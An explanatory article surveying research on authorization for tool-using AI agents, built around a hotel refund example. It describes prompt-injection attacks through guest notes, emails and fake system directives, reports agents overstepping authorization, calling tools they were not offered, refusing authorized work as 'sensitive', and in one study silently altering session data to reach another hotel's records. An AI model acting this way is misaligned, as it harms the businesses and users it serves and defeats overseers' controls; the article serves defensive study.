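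Because MiniScope works at the level of scopes, it would let Dana's agent refund any booking. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop an attack that stays within the granted scopes, such as the same call with different arguments. The agent also writes the plan, and may already have followed an attacker's instructions when it does. In one of their examples, an email contains an instruction to delete the message after replying. MiniScope calculates the smallest permission for a plan that now includes deletion, and the user has to notice that a request to answer an email requires full access to the mailbox.

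### Letting a model draft the grant

Progent limits individual arguments in tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then drafts rules such as "allow `issue_refund` when the booking is 4471 and the amount is at most 180". Ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows.

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough detail for a complete policy. If Dana asks the agent to refund whatever the cancellation terms allow on booking 4471, the initial policy might permit only a lookup. The lookup shows the guest is due 180 euros, and the model proposes a new rule allowing a refund of that amount. But the booking record also contains text from the guest, so an attacker could influence the proposal.

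Progent therefore compares the new policy with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows and P′ is the proposed policy, there are two cases:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)    narrowing: apply automatically
A(P′) ⊄ A(P)    expansion: ask for approval
```

Adding the refund expands the agent's permissions, so someone has to approve it. Removing the lookup afterwards narrows them. If a guest's note leads the model to propose refunds on other bookings, the solver identifies that as an expansion too. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

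With Progent, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 percent without a defense to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a benchmark Muruaga also used, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ran the agents and drafted the policies. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues also added a hand-written rule that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools.

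In these main tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. Since nobody refused an expansion, the low attack rates came from the quality of the model's drafts. In further tests on AgentDojo, the first draft alone, without any updates, reduced the attack rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Like Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, Progent can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* also warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy. The solver detects such a change, but the protection depends on someone refusing it.

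### Matching scopes to the meaning of the request

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Cisco in which the authorization server grants only the requested scopes that fit the user's task. Normally, the server sees which scopes an agent requests but not what the user asked for. Here, a trusted proxy records the user's original words and passes them to the server, so a hijacked agent can't misrepresent the task.

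El Helou and colleagues compared two ways of judging whether a requested tool fits the task. In the first, a model writes a description of the ideal tool for the task. The server converts this description and those of the available tools into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The server accepts the requested tool only if it is the closest match and similar enough. In the second, the server asks a model whether the tool fits.

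The ASTRA dataset pairs tasks with both suitable and unsuitable scopes. The experiments showed that using models to match tasks to scopes has potential but also limits, particularly as a task needs more scopes.

The embedding method picks the single best match, so it works poorly for tasks that need several tools. For "refund 180 euros on booking 4471", the closest match would probably be `issue_refund`. The server might then refuse `get_booking`, although the agent needs it to check what the guest paid. El Helou and colleagues call this under-scoping, the opposite risk to the broad permissions that agents usually get. Asking a model about each tool separately avoids the search for one best match but still relies on the model's judgment. Neither method limits the refund to 180 euros, because both only decide whether to grant a scope.

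Researchers have also trained a model to set narrower limits when it delegates to other agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that must decide whether satellite images justify changing a property boundary, and that assigns the images, the survey measurements and the legal definition to three sub-agents. The trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and files than the untrained model did, and the agents still completed the task. This is a single case, and the limits depend on what the model learned, so a company would still want to set the maximum permissions by hand.

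### Why the plan matters

A grant can be minimal for a plan and still be too broad for the task. Suppose Dana's agent decides to find the payment by exporting every transaction from the past month and searching the file. The smallest set of permissions that a system like MiniScope could find for this plan would include the export, even though the agent could have looked up booking 4471 directly.

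Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to begin when the agent chooses a plan. The agent should consider plans that would do the job well enough and look for one that fits within its current grant:

```
find a plan π that achieves the goal to the required quality
such that A(π) ⊆ G
```

A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs, and G is the set the agent already has. If several plans qualify, the agent can compare the access, cost and user effort each one requires. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extension, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the request.

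Agents often don't choose the less intrusive option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30 percent of the time, even though a less powerful one would have been enough. The paper attributes this partly to agents planning without information about privilege, and proposes that they take privilege into account as they plan.

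Plans can be hard to rank because one might let the agent read sensitive records on the company's own systems, while another might send less sensitive data to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang suggest showing such trade-offs instead of reducing them to a single score. For the hotel, an administrator could decide once that guests' data must not leave the company, and the agent would then consider only plans that comply.

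An agent may also need some access before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing a limited exploration first and treating any further access as a separate request. For Dana's refund, the application could let the agent read booking 4471, then grant permission for the refund once the agent has a plan.

### What narrow grants cost

A grant that is too narrow stops legitimate work. If the guest on booking 4471 paid in two installments, the bank may require two refunds of 90 euros, but Dana's grant allows only one. The agent then has to give up or ask for more permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege methods. It recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks a method prevents.

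Asking the user about every call avoids wrong refusals but interrupts the work. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public misuse reports across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely have to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. Zhu and colleagues report that some products ask about every call, some ask only about risky ones, and others ask once when the user connects a service.

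People who see too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Research on these systems mostly measures how often they prompt users, not how carefully people respond. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use with four kinds of user. Between 18 and 60 percent of requests led to a question, depending on the user. A simulated user played by a language model, which decided case by case, had to answer about a quarter as many questions as under a system with separate permissions for every function. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier studies with rates of 30 to 60 percent for sensitive tasks such as clinical work and 10 to 20 percent for agents that operate websites and other screens.

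These figures show that a system can ask fewer questions while becoming less secure. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing questions because the agent had collected every permission it needed. It would keep those permissions for future sessions, which is close to the standing access that task grants are meant to replace. Simulated users don't get tired, so the figures can't show when real people would stop reading the questions.

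Progent requires approval less often because it applies narrower policies automatically. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. This figure can't be compared directly with the Gmail rates, which count users' requests rather than policy updates. Benchmark tasks like AgentDojo's also tend to be clearer than the ones people give agents at work.

Other proposals predict what the user would decide. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that learns people's preferences for sharing data in different situations. Another system, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant, which can ask the user if necessary. Zhu and colleagues think prediction could reduce the number of questions users have to answer, but warn that current models do it unreliably. A prediction that Dana would approve a refund is also not the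 same as her approval, so the hotel might accept a prediction for reading a booking but not for paying out money.

Reusing an approval is safer if its limits are clear. One decision may take several calls to carry out, and Zhou and Zhang suggest asking again only when a call goes beyond what the user approved. *Beyond OAuth* goes further by treating a specific request as authorization for exactly the operations it requires. Sharma and colleagues argue that this spares users from approving each call, including values they never specified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that it can be unclear which operations a request requires, and that a manipulated prompt may produce a broader grant than the user intended.

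Dana's request already names the booking and the amount, so asking her to confirm the same refund would add little. If the agent finds that the bank needs two payments of 90 euros, the application can ask her to approve the split and show her that the total is still 180. The application would ask her only when her request doesn't cover the agent's next action.

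## Checking every call outside the model

Dana's task grant allows one refund of up to 180 euros on booking 4471, but it protects the hotel only if something checks each tool call against it. An enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the model, makes this check and allows or refuses each call before it takes effect.

### Offering a tool and allowing a call

Agent software usually controls which tools it offers to a model. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating. Here, "capability" means an available tool, not the unforgeable reference that Hardy favored. Per-call authorization separately decides whether a particular call, with its actual values, may go ahead for this user.

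Most software also checks a call against the tool's schema, a formal description of its arguments. If the refund tool takes the payee's account number, a schema can reject a number with a missing digit. But it would accept a thief's complete account number, because it doesn't specify whom the hotel may pay.

Hiding a tool works better than telling a model not to use it. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks designed to make them choose a forbidden tool. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to process an urgent refund. Even with a list of permitted tools in their instructions, the models chose a forbidden one in 4 to 37 percent of tasks. When a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the set of available tools before the model received it, the rate fell to zero, as the design guarantees. The models were small or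 older ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5), and the test required them to call some tool every time, which may have raised the rates.

A model can also call a tool it was not offered. *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes a Claude model that guessed the name of a function missing from its list. The function existed in the same environment, so the software ran it. In another test, a model that was supposed only to list issues on GitHub called a different function and retrieved Czapla's email address. The behavior was erratic, and adding an exclamation mark to one prompt made the model decline. A few lines of code can block such calls by comparing the name in each call with the list of offered tools. Uppala's gateway also makes this check, but the check still lets the model choose the amount and the payee.

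*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that agents load from their workspace. Between 84 and 96 percent of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the software around the model.

### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, audited three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read fixed versions of their public source code to see whether the default code checks the actual values in a model's call against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

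None of the three did. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes each call, but that code's return value does not reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that a tool of that name exists and passes it the model's values. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a restricted key, so a company can block an agent from issuing any refunds. But if the company allows refunds, the toolkit forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplied.

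To show that this matters in practice, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated merchant and gave it a call to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit covers default settings, and a developer can add the missing check or require a person to approve calls. It excludes Stripe's remote server, which may apply further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't present the gap as a vulnerability in any of the products, because the products leave authorization to the developer by design.

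### Five checks on one refund

Mellafe Zuvic's enforcement point, ScopeGate, applies five stages in order. Suppose the refund tool takes a booking, an amount and a payee. For Dana's task, the booking company has loaded a policy that lists this tool, booking 4471 and the card the guest paid with, with a ceiling of 180 euros. In the first version of the call, the model enters booking 4471, 180 euros and that card. In the second, a guest's note has led the model to replace the card with a stranger's bank account.

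| Stage | Question | Dana's refund | Same call, changed payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Authorization | Are the restricted values on their lists? | Yes | No, so ScopeGate refuses |
| Money ceiling | Is the amount a real number from 0 to 180? | Yes | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Has the application attached a key that identifies repeats? | Yes | Not reached |
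| Default deny | Did the call pass every stage without an error? | Yes, so the tool runs | Not reached |

The money check is easy to get wrong. Testing whether the special value NaN ("not a number") is larger or smaller than any number always returns false. A rule that refuses amounts greater than 180 therefore lets NaN through, as an early version of ScopeGate did. The current version requires a finite number within the range.

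The published algorithm compares each argument with its own list of allowed values, not with the other arguments. If the policy listed every guest's card, a refund on booking 4471 to another guest's card would pass. The algorithm also requires a key but doesn't count refunds, so two refunds with different keys would both pass.

In tests, ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attacks, which included values with invisible characters and lookalike letters. In a further test, another model, GLM-5.2, received the reason for each refusal and could adjust its attack over 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test.

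These are small tests of the author's own tool. The ten legitimate calls are especially weak evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused one call in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of allowing all ten. The attacks are realistic enough. In a companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic, when the attack posed as part of the user's task, 12 inexpensive models attempted an unauthorized action in 60 percent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models did so in 19 percent.

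### Why the policy can't come from the model

A guest's note can change the payee that the model proposes, but not the list of permitted payees. That protection disappears if a model writes the list, because the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out model output at every stage of the policy, including when a company drafts it, loads it at the start of a session or refreshes it later. If an agent could add accounts to the hotel's list of verified payees, an attacker could get a stranger's account added and later request a refund to it. The enforcement point would allow the payment because the account was on the list.

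With an independent policy, the enforcement point can also refuse a bad call without identifying its cause. It refuses access to the stranger's account whether the cause was a guest's note, a hidden backdoor in the model or an ordinary mistake.

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system in which a model drafts the rules, would not meet this standard. Its first draft is less exposed than the standard suggests, because the model sees only the user's request and the tool list when writing it, not the guest's note. But a drafting error could still make the policy too broad.

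Shah and Kathrotia describe a middle way in which a model extracts facts from text and fixed rules make the decision. For example, a model might extract the cancellation date from a hotel guest's message, and a rule would determine whether the guest is due a refund. The guest could lie about the date, so the hotel should use its own booking record where it has one.

### Whether the model could make the decision itself

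Letting the model decide which requests to carry out would avoid the work of writing and maintaining rules for an enforcement point. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make these decisions, using 135 pairs of scenarios in a fictional consulting firm. The two scenarios in each pair have the same user prompt, document, tool and target file, and differ only in one fact supplied by the surrounding software.

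In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include emailing a client's contact list to someone at the firm. The agent should send the list if a verified colleague wrote the memo, but not if an unverified outsider did. In other pairs, the session has permission for the action in one case but not the other.

A model passes a pair only if it acts in one half and refrains from acting in the other. A model that always refuses or always acts therefore scores zero on this measure, called joint pass. The table shows averages for ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers ran in April and May 2026.

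| What the model receives | Joint pass | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization context | 5.8% | 40.1% | 61.0% |
| The source of each text | 20.1% | 54.4% | 63.2% |
| The session's permissions | 45.9% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| Both | 49.3% | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Both, with every unauthorized call blocked | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

Without context, the two halves look identical to the model, so the 5.8 percent is random variation. Context made the models much better at refusing unauthorized requests but hardly changed how often they completed authorized ones. Even with both kinds of information, they left 37 percent of authorized requests undone. In 22 percent of a sample of 500 such failures from across the tests, the model refused because the material seemed sensitive and didn't mention permissions. Some other failures came from the five-turn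 limit, so the 37 percent overstates how often the models deliberately refused.

Siu and colleagues calculated the last row from the earlier runs, assuming a perfect check. Ordinary code can do this check when whether a call is allowed depends on a list of permissions. When it depends on which document prompted the call, the software would have to trace that document's influence through the model, so the 63 percent is a best case. Blocking can't raise it, because an outside check can't make a model issue a call it would not otherwise make.

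The researchers also audited four open-source runtimes, programs that connect models to chat channels and tools: OpenClaw, NemoClaw, SecLawAI and IronClaw. None gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. IronClaw keeps such an identifier internally but drops it before the text reaches the model, and SecLawAI passes on the chat's number and the sender's first name. They found no check that compared a tool call with the user's permissions or with the source of the text that prompted it. The omission is easier to defend in OpenClaw, which its developers intend as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. On a hotel's shared front-desk agent, though, the model couldn't reliably tell Dana's request from the trainee's.

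Newer models still exceed their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks based on documented cases of agents overstepping. The user's plain-language request set the limits, and no access control blocked violations. Agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5 to 26.6 percent depending on the model and setup. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. In matched tasks, the violation rate was 23.5 percent under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent under malicious instructions. Stronger models have appeared since, and the results can't show whether models improved over the summer because the tasks differ from *SudoBench*'s.

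A separate model that only reviews calls can do much better. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three reviewer models on 1,215 requests, each with a formal policy and the relevant facts. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1 percent, wrongly approving one request and wrongly refusing ten. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard was right on 84.2 percent, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on 69.4 percent. The correct answers came from policy engines, which are ordinary programs that evaluate formal rules, so a company doesn't need a model to check requests like these.

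Reviewer models are more useful when the rules exist only in prose. In a second test with 160 such cases, Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard made no mistakes. But the format of the review mattered a lot. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it failed to give a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked all of those calls, so counting only blocked calls would have made a failing reviewer look strict.

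In the test with formal policies, requiring Safeguard's approval as well as Qwen3.5-27B's removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests. The booking company could reasonably use a reviewer model to question unusual refunds, as long as the model can't approve a call that the fixed rules refuse.

### Where to put the check

A company can put an enforcement point inside the application, beside it, at a gateway that several agents share, or at the resource itself, such as the booking service. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate only inside an application but expects the same protection in the other places if every call that has an effect passes through ScopeGate. This is harder to ensure in some places than in others.

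| Placement | What it can see | What can go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | Dana's session, her task grant and the proposed call | Code that calls a tool directly, without the check |
| Beside the application | Calls that leave the application | Actions inside the application and connections that avoid the checker |
| Shared gateway | Calls from many agents, and the results | Direct connections to tools and actions inside a code sandbox |
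| At the resource | Every request for its data, and the current state of each record | Copies of the data held elsewhere |

A check inside the application has the most information about the task, but it may cover only the tools that developers remembered to connect to it. A sidecar is a separate program that runs beside the application and intercepts its outgoing calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sidecars for quick local decisions and a central gateway for decisions that involve several agents, such as those about a shared budget. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) similarly proposes managing policy centrally while running the checks close to the agents and tools. A single gateway is simpler to operate and audit, but if it fails, the agents lose access to their tools.

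A gateway helps only if agents have to use it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a design in which the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's workload identity, so an agent that tries another route can't connect. At PocketOS, the agent sent its request to Railway with a token it had found. That request could have bypassed a gateway in front of the company's approved tools, but it would have gone through a check at Railway.

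A gateway can also limit the data that reaches the model. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that can narrow a query before it reaches a service and remove records or fields, such as a guest's home address, from the answer before the model receives it. The service would receive only a valid credential and a valid request, with no indication of which records the task required.

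Checking calls outside the model requires trustworthy information about the caller and the call. The platform has to attach the agent's identity outside the arguments that the model writes. Otherwise, an agent could select a more permissive policy by giving another agent's name. The gateway also needs an accurate translation of each call into actions, records and fields. If the translation leaves out an argument that affects who receives the data, no rule can restrict that argument.

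Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of the system with four models and simulated copies of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, the share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or action fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent. Agents completed fewer tasks overall, 60.9 percent instead of 79.1, but they completed more tasks both usefully and safely. The gateway couldn't control what the model inferred. Four answers contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received, and in another trial the agent inferred something from the number of rows left after filtering. The researchers work at Redpanda, which uses a fuller version in production.

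A check at the resource is the hardest to bypass and uses the most current information. The booking service has a record that someone refunded booking 4471 a minute ago, even if the application's record is out of date. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual object before making a decision and then confirms that the operation reaches that object. But a resource gets information about the task only from the token and the request, so it can't enforce a limit that neither contains.

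For Dana's refund, the booking company should therefore check the call at two points. The application can compare it with her task grant, and the booking service can verify the token, the tenant and the state of the booking. If an agent bypasses the first check, the second can still keep it out of another hotel's records.

### How a correct policy gets lost on the way

Even with checks in the right places, a limit can be lost between them. Dana's 180-euro limit would be lost at a payment provider that accepts only a general refund scope. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system correctly records the restrictions on content and recipient, but when it requests a credential for the mail service, it turns them into a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the credential and would then deliver the summary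 to Bob, or a different document to Alice.

No single component has broken its own rules, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement for the whole system as a condition:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives every effect those controls would allow, and α describes these effects in the policy's own terms. All of them must fall within ⟦P⟧, the effects the policy allows. In the example, the controls would let the agent send mail to Bob, which the policy does not allow, so the condition fails. A system that blocks some permitted mail would still meet the condition, but the agent would get less useful work done.

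Suppose Dana's agent is allowed to email the guest a receipt for the refund. If the mail service can't check recipients or content, the application could check that the recipient matches the address on booking 4471 and that the attachment matches the receipt from the booking service. It would also have to keep the mail credential from the agent, which could otherwise contact the mail service directly and bypass both checks.

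The check must also reflect what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, which list the data a tool may access or send, who may receive it and what the tool may change. An enforcement point could compare this list with the policy before allowing a call. The list must be updated when the tool's behavior changes. If the mail tool began copying every message to an outside archive, its name and arguments would stay the same, so the check would still approve sending receipts to the guest, and the archive would receive them too.

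## Keeping the choice of tenant away from the model

An enforcement point can apply the right rules to the wrong hotel if the model supplied the tenant number. A model-independent identifier prevents this because its value comes from verified session data or a server lookup, and the model's output can't change it. Dana's refund call still has to include the booking number, since she chooses the booking, but it doesn't need the tenant number because her sign-in already established it.

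### An old flaw in web addresses

Web developers dealt with a similar problem long before language models. Suppose Dana opens her profile at an address that ends in `users/123`. If she changes the number to 124 and sees a colleague's profile, the site has an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). Y-Security's *Insecure Direct Object Reference Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains that the number points directly to a database record and that the site never checks whether the user may see it.

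OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks common software flaws, calls the same flaw in APIs broken object level authorization and puts it first on its 2023 list. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* describes it as the most common and damaging API vulnerability. The flaw arises because servers often don't fully track what a client is doing and rely on the identifiers the client sends. In an example from *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a caller replaces `shop1` with `shop2` in a request and receives the other shop's financial information.

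Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* gives two remedies. The server can check every identifier against the caller's rights, or it can give each session its own references, which have no meaning outside that session.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe what happens when a model writes the request to a server that lacks these checks. They conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to an existing flaw rather than creating the flaw. For example, a booking tool that accepts any hotel number from anyone is faulty even if no model uses it.

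A model changes who can exploit the fault. On an ordinary website, attackers have to send the altered request themselves, so they usually need an account or a stolen session. With an agent, a hotel guest who has neither can write a note that leads the model to enter another hotel's number, and the request arrives with Dana's valid credential. The model can also enter a wrong identifier when there is no attacker, as the agent at PocketOS apparently did with the storage volume.

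### Taking the hotel out of the call

The simplest repair is to remove the tenant number from the tool's arguments. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, compare two versions of a hotel tool:

```
get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)
get_reservations(limit)
```

In both versions, `limit` is the number of reservations to return. In the longer version, the model also supplies a hotel number. In the shorter version, the server takes the hotel number from the session, so for Dana it uses 17, the number in her verified token, whatever the model writes.

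Agent frameworks already support this. According to LangChain's documentation, a developer can add a parameter of the type `ToolRuntime` to a tool. The framework fills in this parameter when the tool runs and leaves it out of the schema it sends to the model. The booking company's tool might look like this:

```python
@tool
def get_reservations(limit: int, runtime: ToolRuntime) -> str:
    """List upcoming reservations."""
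    return find_reservations(runtime.context.hotel_id, limit)
```

The model sees only `limit`. The application passes in `runtime.context` at the start of a run, and its contents can't change until the run ends. `ToolRuntime` also gives tools access to the conversation's state, but tools can update that state, so the state would be a poor place to keep the hotel number. LangChain's earlier guide, *How to pass run time values to tools*, warned that letting a model control the user ID "may lead to a security risk".

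Google offers a similar feature in its MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases. *MCP Toolbox for Databases tool for ADK*, written for Google's agent development kit, shows how a developer can bind a tool's parameters to values that the model never sees, either fixed text or the result of a function. *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, written for Genkit, another Google framework, describes authenticated parameters, which the toolbox fills from an OpenID Connect token.

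Hiding a value from the model doesn't verify it. If the booking application copied the hotel number from Dana's chat message into LangChain's context, the model couldn't change the number, but nobody would have checked it. A value from a signed token comes with evidence of who issued it. Binding a value in the agent's code also restricts only that agent. Another program that calls the same server could still supply a different value, so the server should read the tenant from the token.

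### The stochastic deputy

*The Stochastic Deputy* studies a hotel-management system operated by Fandaqah, where three of the four researchers work. The paper starts from an assumption that developers rarely state, which is that a program's code determines which tenant number it sends. In conventional software, an attacker would have to change that code or steal a credential to send a different number, so checking the number against the user's rights is enough. But when a model chooses the number, its choice depends on everything in its context, including text from strangers.

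Baig and colleagues call a program a stochastic deputy if it meets three conditions:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which of them to use.
- Nothing guarantees that it selects correctly, and the same input can lead to different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through the same channel, so an attacker who can place text there competes with the user.

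They argue that testing can't certify such a program, because a run of successful trials limits the likely failure rate but doesn't rule out failure. They also list Hardy's remedy, the unforgeable reference, among those that a model defeats, but later describe their own design as a direct equivalent of it, which seems more accurate. A signed token that identifies tenant 17 and authorizes access to it does much the same job as Hardy's capability, and the model never has to decide whose authority to use.

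If a server accepts any tenant the user has rights to, one successful prompt injection can reach all of them:

```
Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t)   for every t in E(p)
```

Here p is the user, E(p) is the set of tenants the user may access, Rows(t) is the data of tenant t, and ⋃ combines the data of all those tenants. Dana works only at tenant 17, so an attacker could reach only that hotel's data. A regional manager with rights at tenants 17, 18 and 19 would expose the data of all three, even while working on a single booking at one of them.

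The proposed defense has five parts, which Baig and colleagues call invariants:

| Invariant | Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Interface invariance | No tool has an argument that selects a tenant | The model names another hotel |
| Cryptographic context binding | The user's tenants come only from a token with a verified signature | Someone forges or alters the user's rights |
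| Enforcement relocation | The tenant filter applies below the tool | A developer forgets the filter |
| Transitive scope closure | The filter covers every tenant-owned table in a query | A linked table reveals another hotel's data |
| Egress minimization | One function removes unneeded personal data from every result | A tool returns more than the task requires |

Software has to parse even a correctly signed token carefully. During development, the team found that its code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore have been treated as the same hotel.

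The researchers used tests and an analysis of the code, not a formal proof, to check whether their software maintains the five invariants. The analysis found that every tool that used the database went through the module that adds the tenant filter.

### What the 373 trials found

To test interface invariance, the team gave agents a hotel task for a user who had rights at three hotels and was working at one. The first version of the tool took a hotel argument, which the server checked against the user's rights. The second had no hotel argument. The third kept the checked argument, and the prompt added a rule against retrieving another hotel's data. The team used the server's log, rather than the agent's account, to count a leak whenever a result contained a record from a hotel other than the one where the user was working.

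The 373 trials covered eight model configurations from five providers. In 130 of them, the user's message contained an ordinary business request to pull the same figures for another hotel as part of a comparison.

| Version of the tool | Trials | Trials with an observed attempt | Trials with a leak | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked hotel argument | 41 | 26 | 26 | All eight |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12, none through the tool | All eight |
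| Checked argument and prompt rule | 33 | 0 | 0 | Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models |

With the checked argument, the three GPT-5.6 models declined the request in all 15 of their trials. The other models attempted it in all 26 of theirs, and the server returned the data every time. Some agents raised the question of authorization but still included the other hotel's figures.

Without the argument, the tool never served another hotel's data. In 12 trials, however, the agent obtained the records by altering unprotected data that determined the session's hotel. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13. The agent didn't tell the user in any of these 12 trials. Removing the argument therefore protects a hotel only if the agent can't change the value that replaces it.

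The production system lists the user's hotels in a signed token, which the test setup lacked. In a separate test, the production server refused all seven requests with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials. The team did not run an end-to-end test of whether the server accepts a valid token.

The prompt rule appears to have worked as well as removing the argument, but the comparison is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the two models that altered the session data, never received the business request together with the rule. The GPT-5.6 models declined that request even without the rule. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from Claude Opus 5, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. Even across all 33 trials with the rule, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 percent.

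Another 240 trials used prompt injection, either in a message styled as a system directive or in a guest's note. With the checked argument, 46 of 132 trials leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the false directive in all 18 trials and the guest's note in 9 of 18. GPT-5.4 mini followed every directive but none of the notes. Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models followed neither.

Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 injection trials of the other two versions, and present this as support for the interface without a hotel argument. But they ran those trials only on Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, which had refused the same injections when the argument was available, so the trials provide no independent evidence that the interface stopped anything. The design itself is stronger support, because a tool without a hotel argument gives the model no way to request another hotel.

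### What a checked hotel number already guarantees

The paper's formal goal, scope confinement, requires every record returned in a user's session to belong to a tenant the user has rights to. A server that checks the hotel argument already meets this goal, because it would let the regional manager read from tenants 17, 18 and 19 but refuse a request for tenant 20. None of the 26 leaks through the checked argument violated the goal, since the user had rights at all three hotels.

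The improvement in the experiment came from pinning the session to one hotel. Removing the argument would not be enough by itself, because the database filter in the full design covers every tenant in the user's token. Even without an attack, `get_reservations(limit)` could return reservations from all of the manager's hotels at once, which is the same reach as in the formula.

When a tool must act on one of several hotels, the design has an earlier tool list the user's hotels, the agent select one, and the server check the selection. But this returns the choice to the model, and a guest's note could influence it. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal limits reads to what the user is entitled to see, not necessarily to the tenant intended for the session.

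Because Dana works at only one hotel, correctly checking the hotel ID argument and removing it give the same isolation. Removing it is still worthwhile because developers don't have to remember to check it in each new tool, and the model can't delay Dana's work by writing 18 instead of 17.

The request behind the 26 leaks could also have been legitimate. A manager with rights at all three hotels might reasonably make it, and the server had no way to tell whether the manager really wanted it. Pinning the session blocks legitimate comparisons too, so the application has to give managers another way to make them.

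### Users who work at several hotels

The booking company could have the regional manager choose a hotel from an ordinary menu before the agent starts. The application would then request a token for tenant 17 only, and every tool in that session would use it. The authorization server would still hold the manager's wider rights, but the model's output couldn't invoke them.

To move to tenant 18, the manager would choose again, and the application would request another token and start the agent with an empty context. The new token would stop the agent from reading more of tenant 17's data, but if the old context were kept, records the agent had already read could end up in an email to tenant 18's staff, and a malicious note from a guest at tenant 17 would still be in the context.

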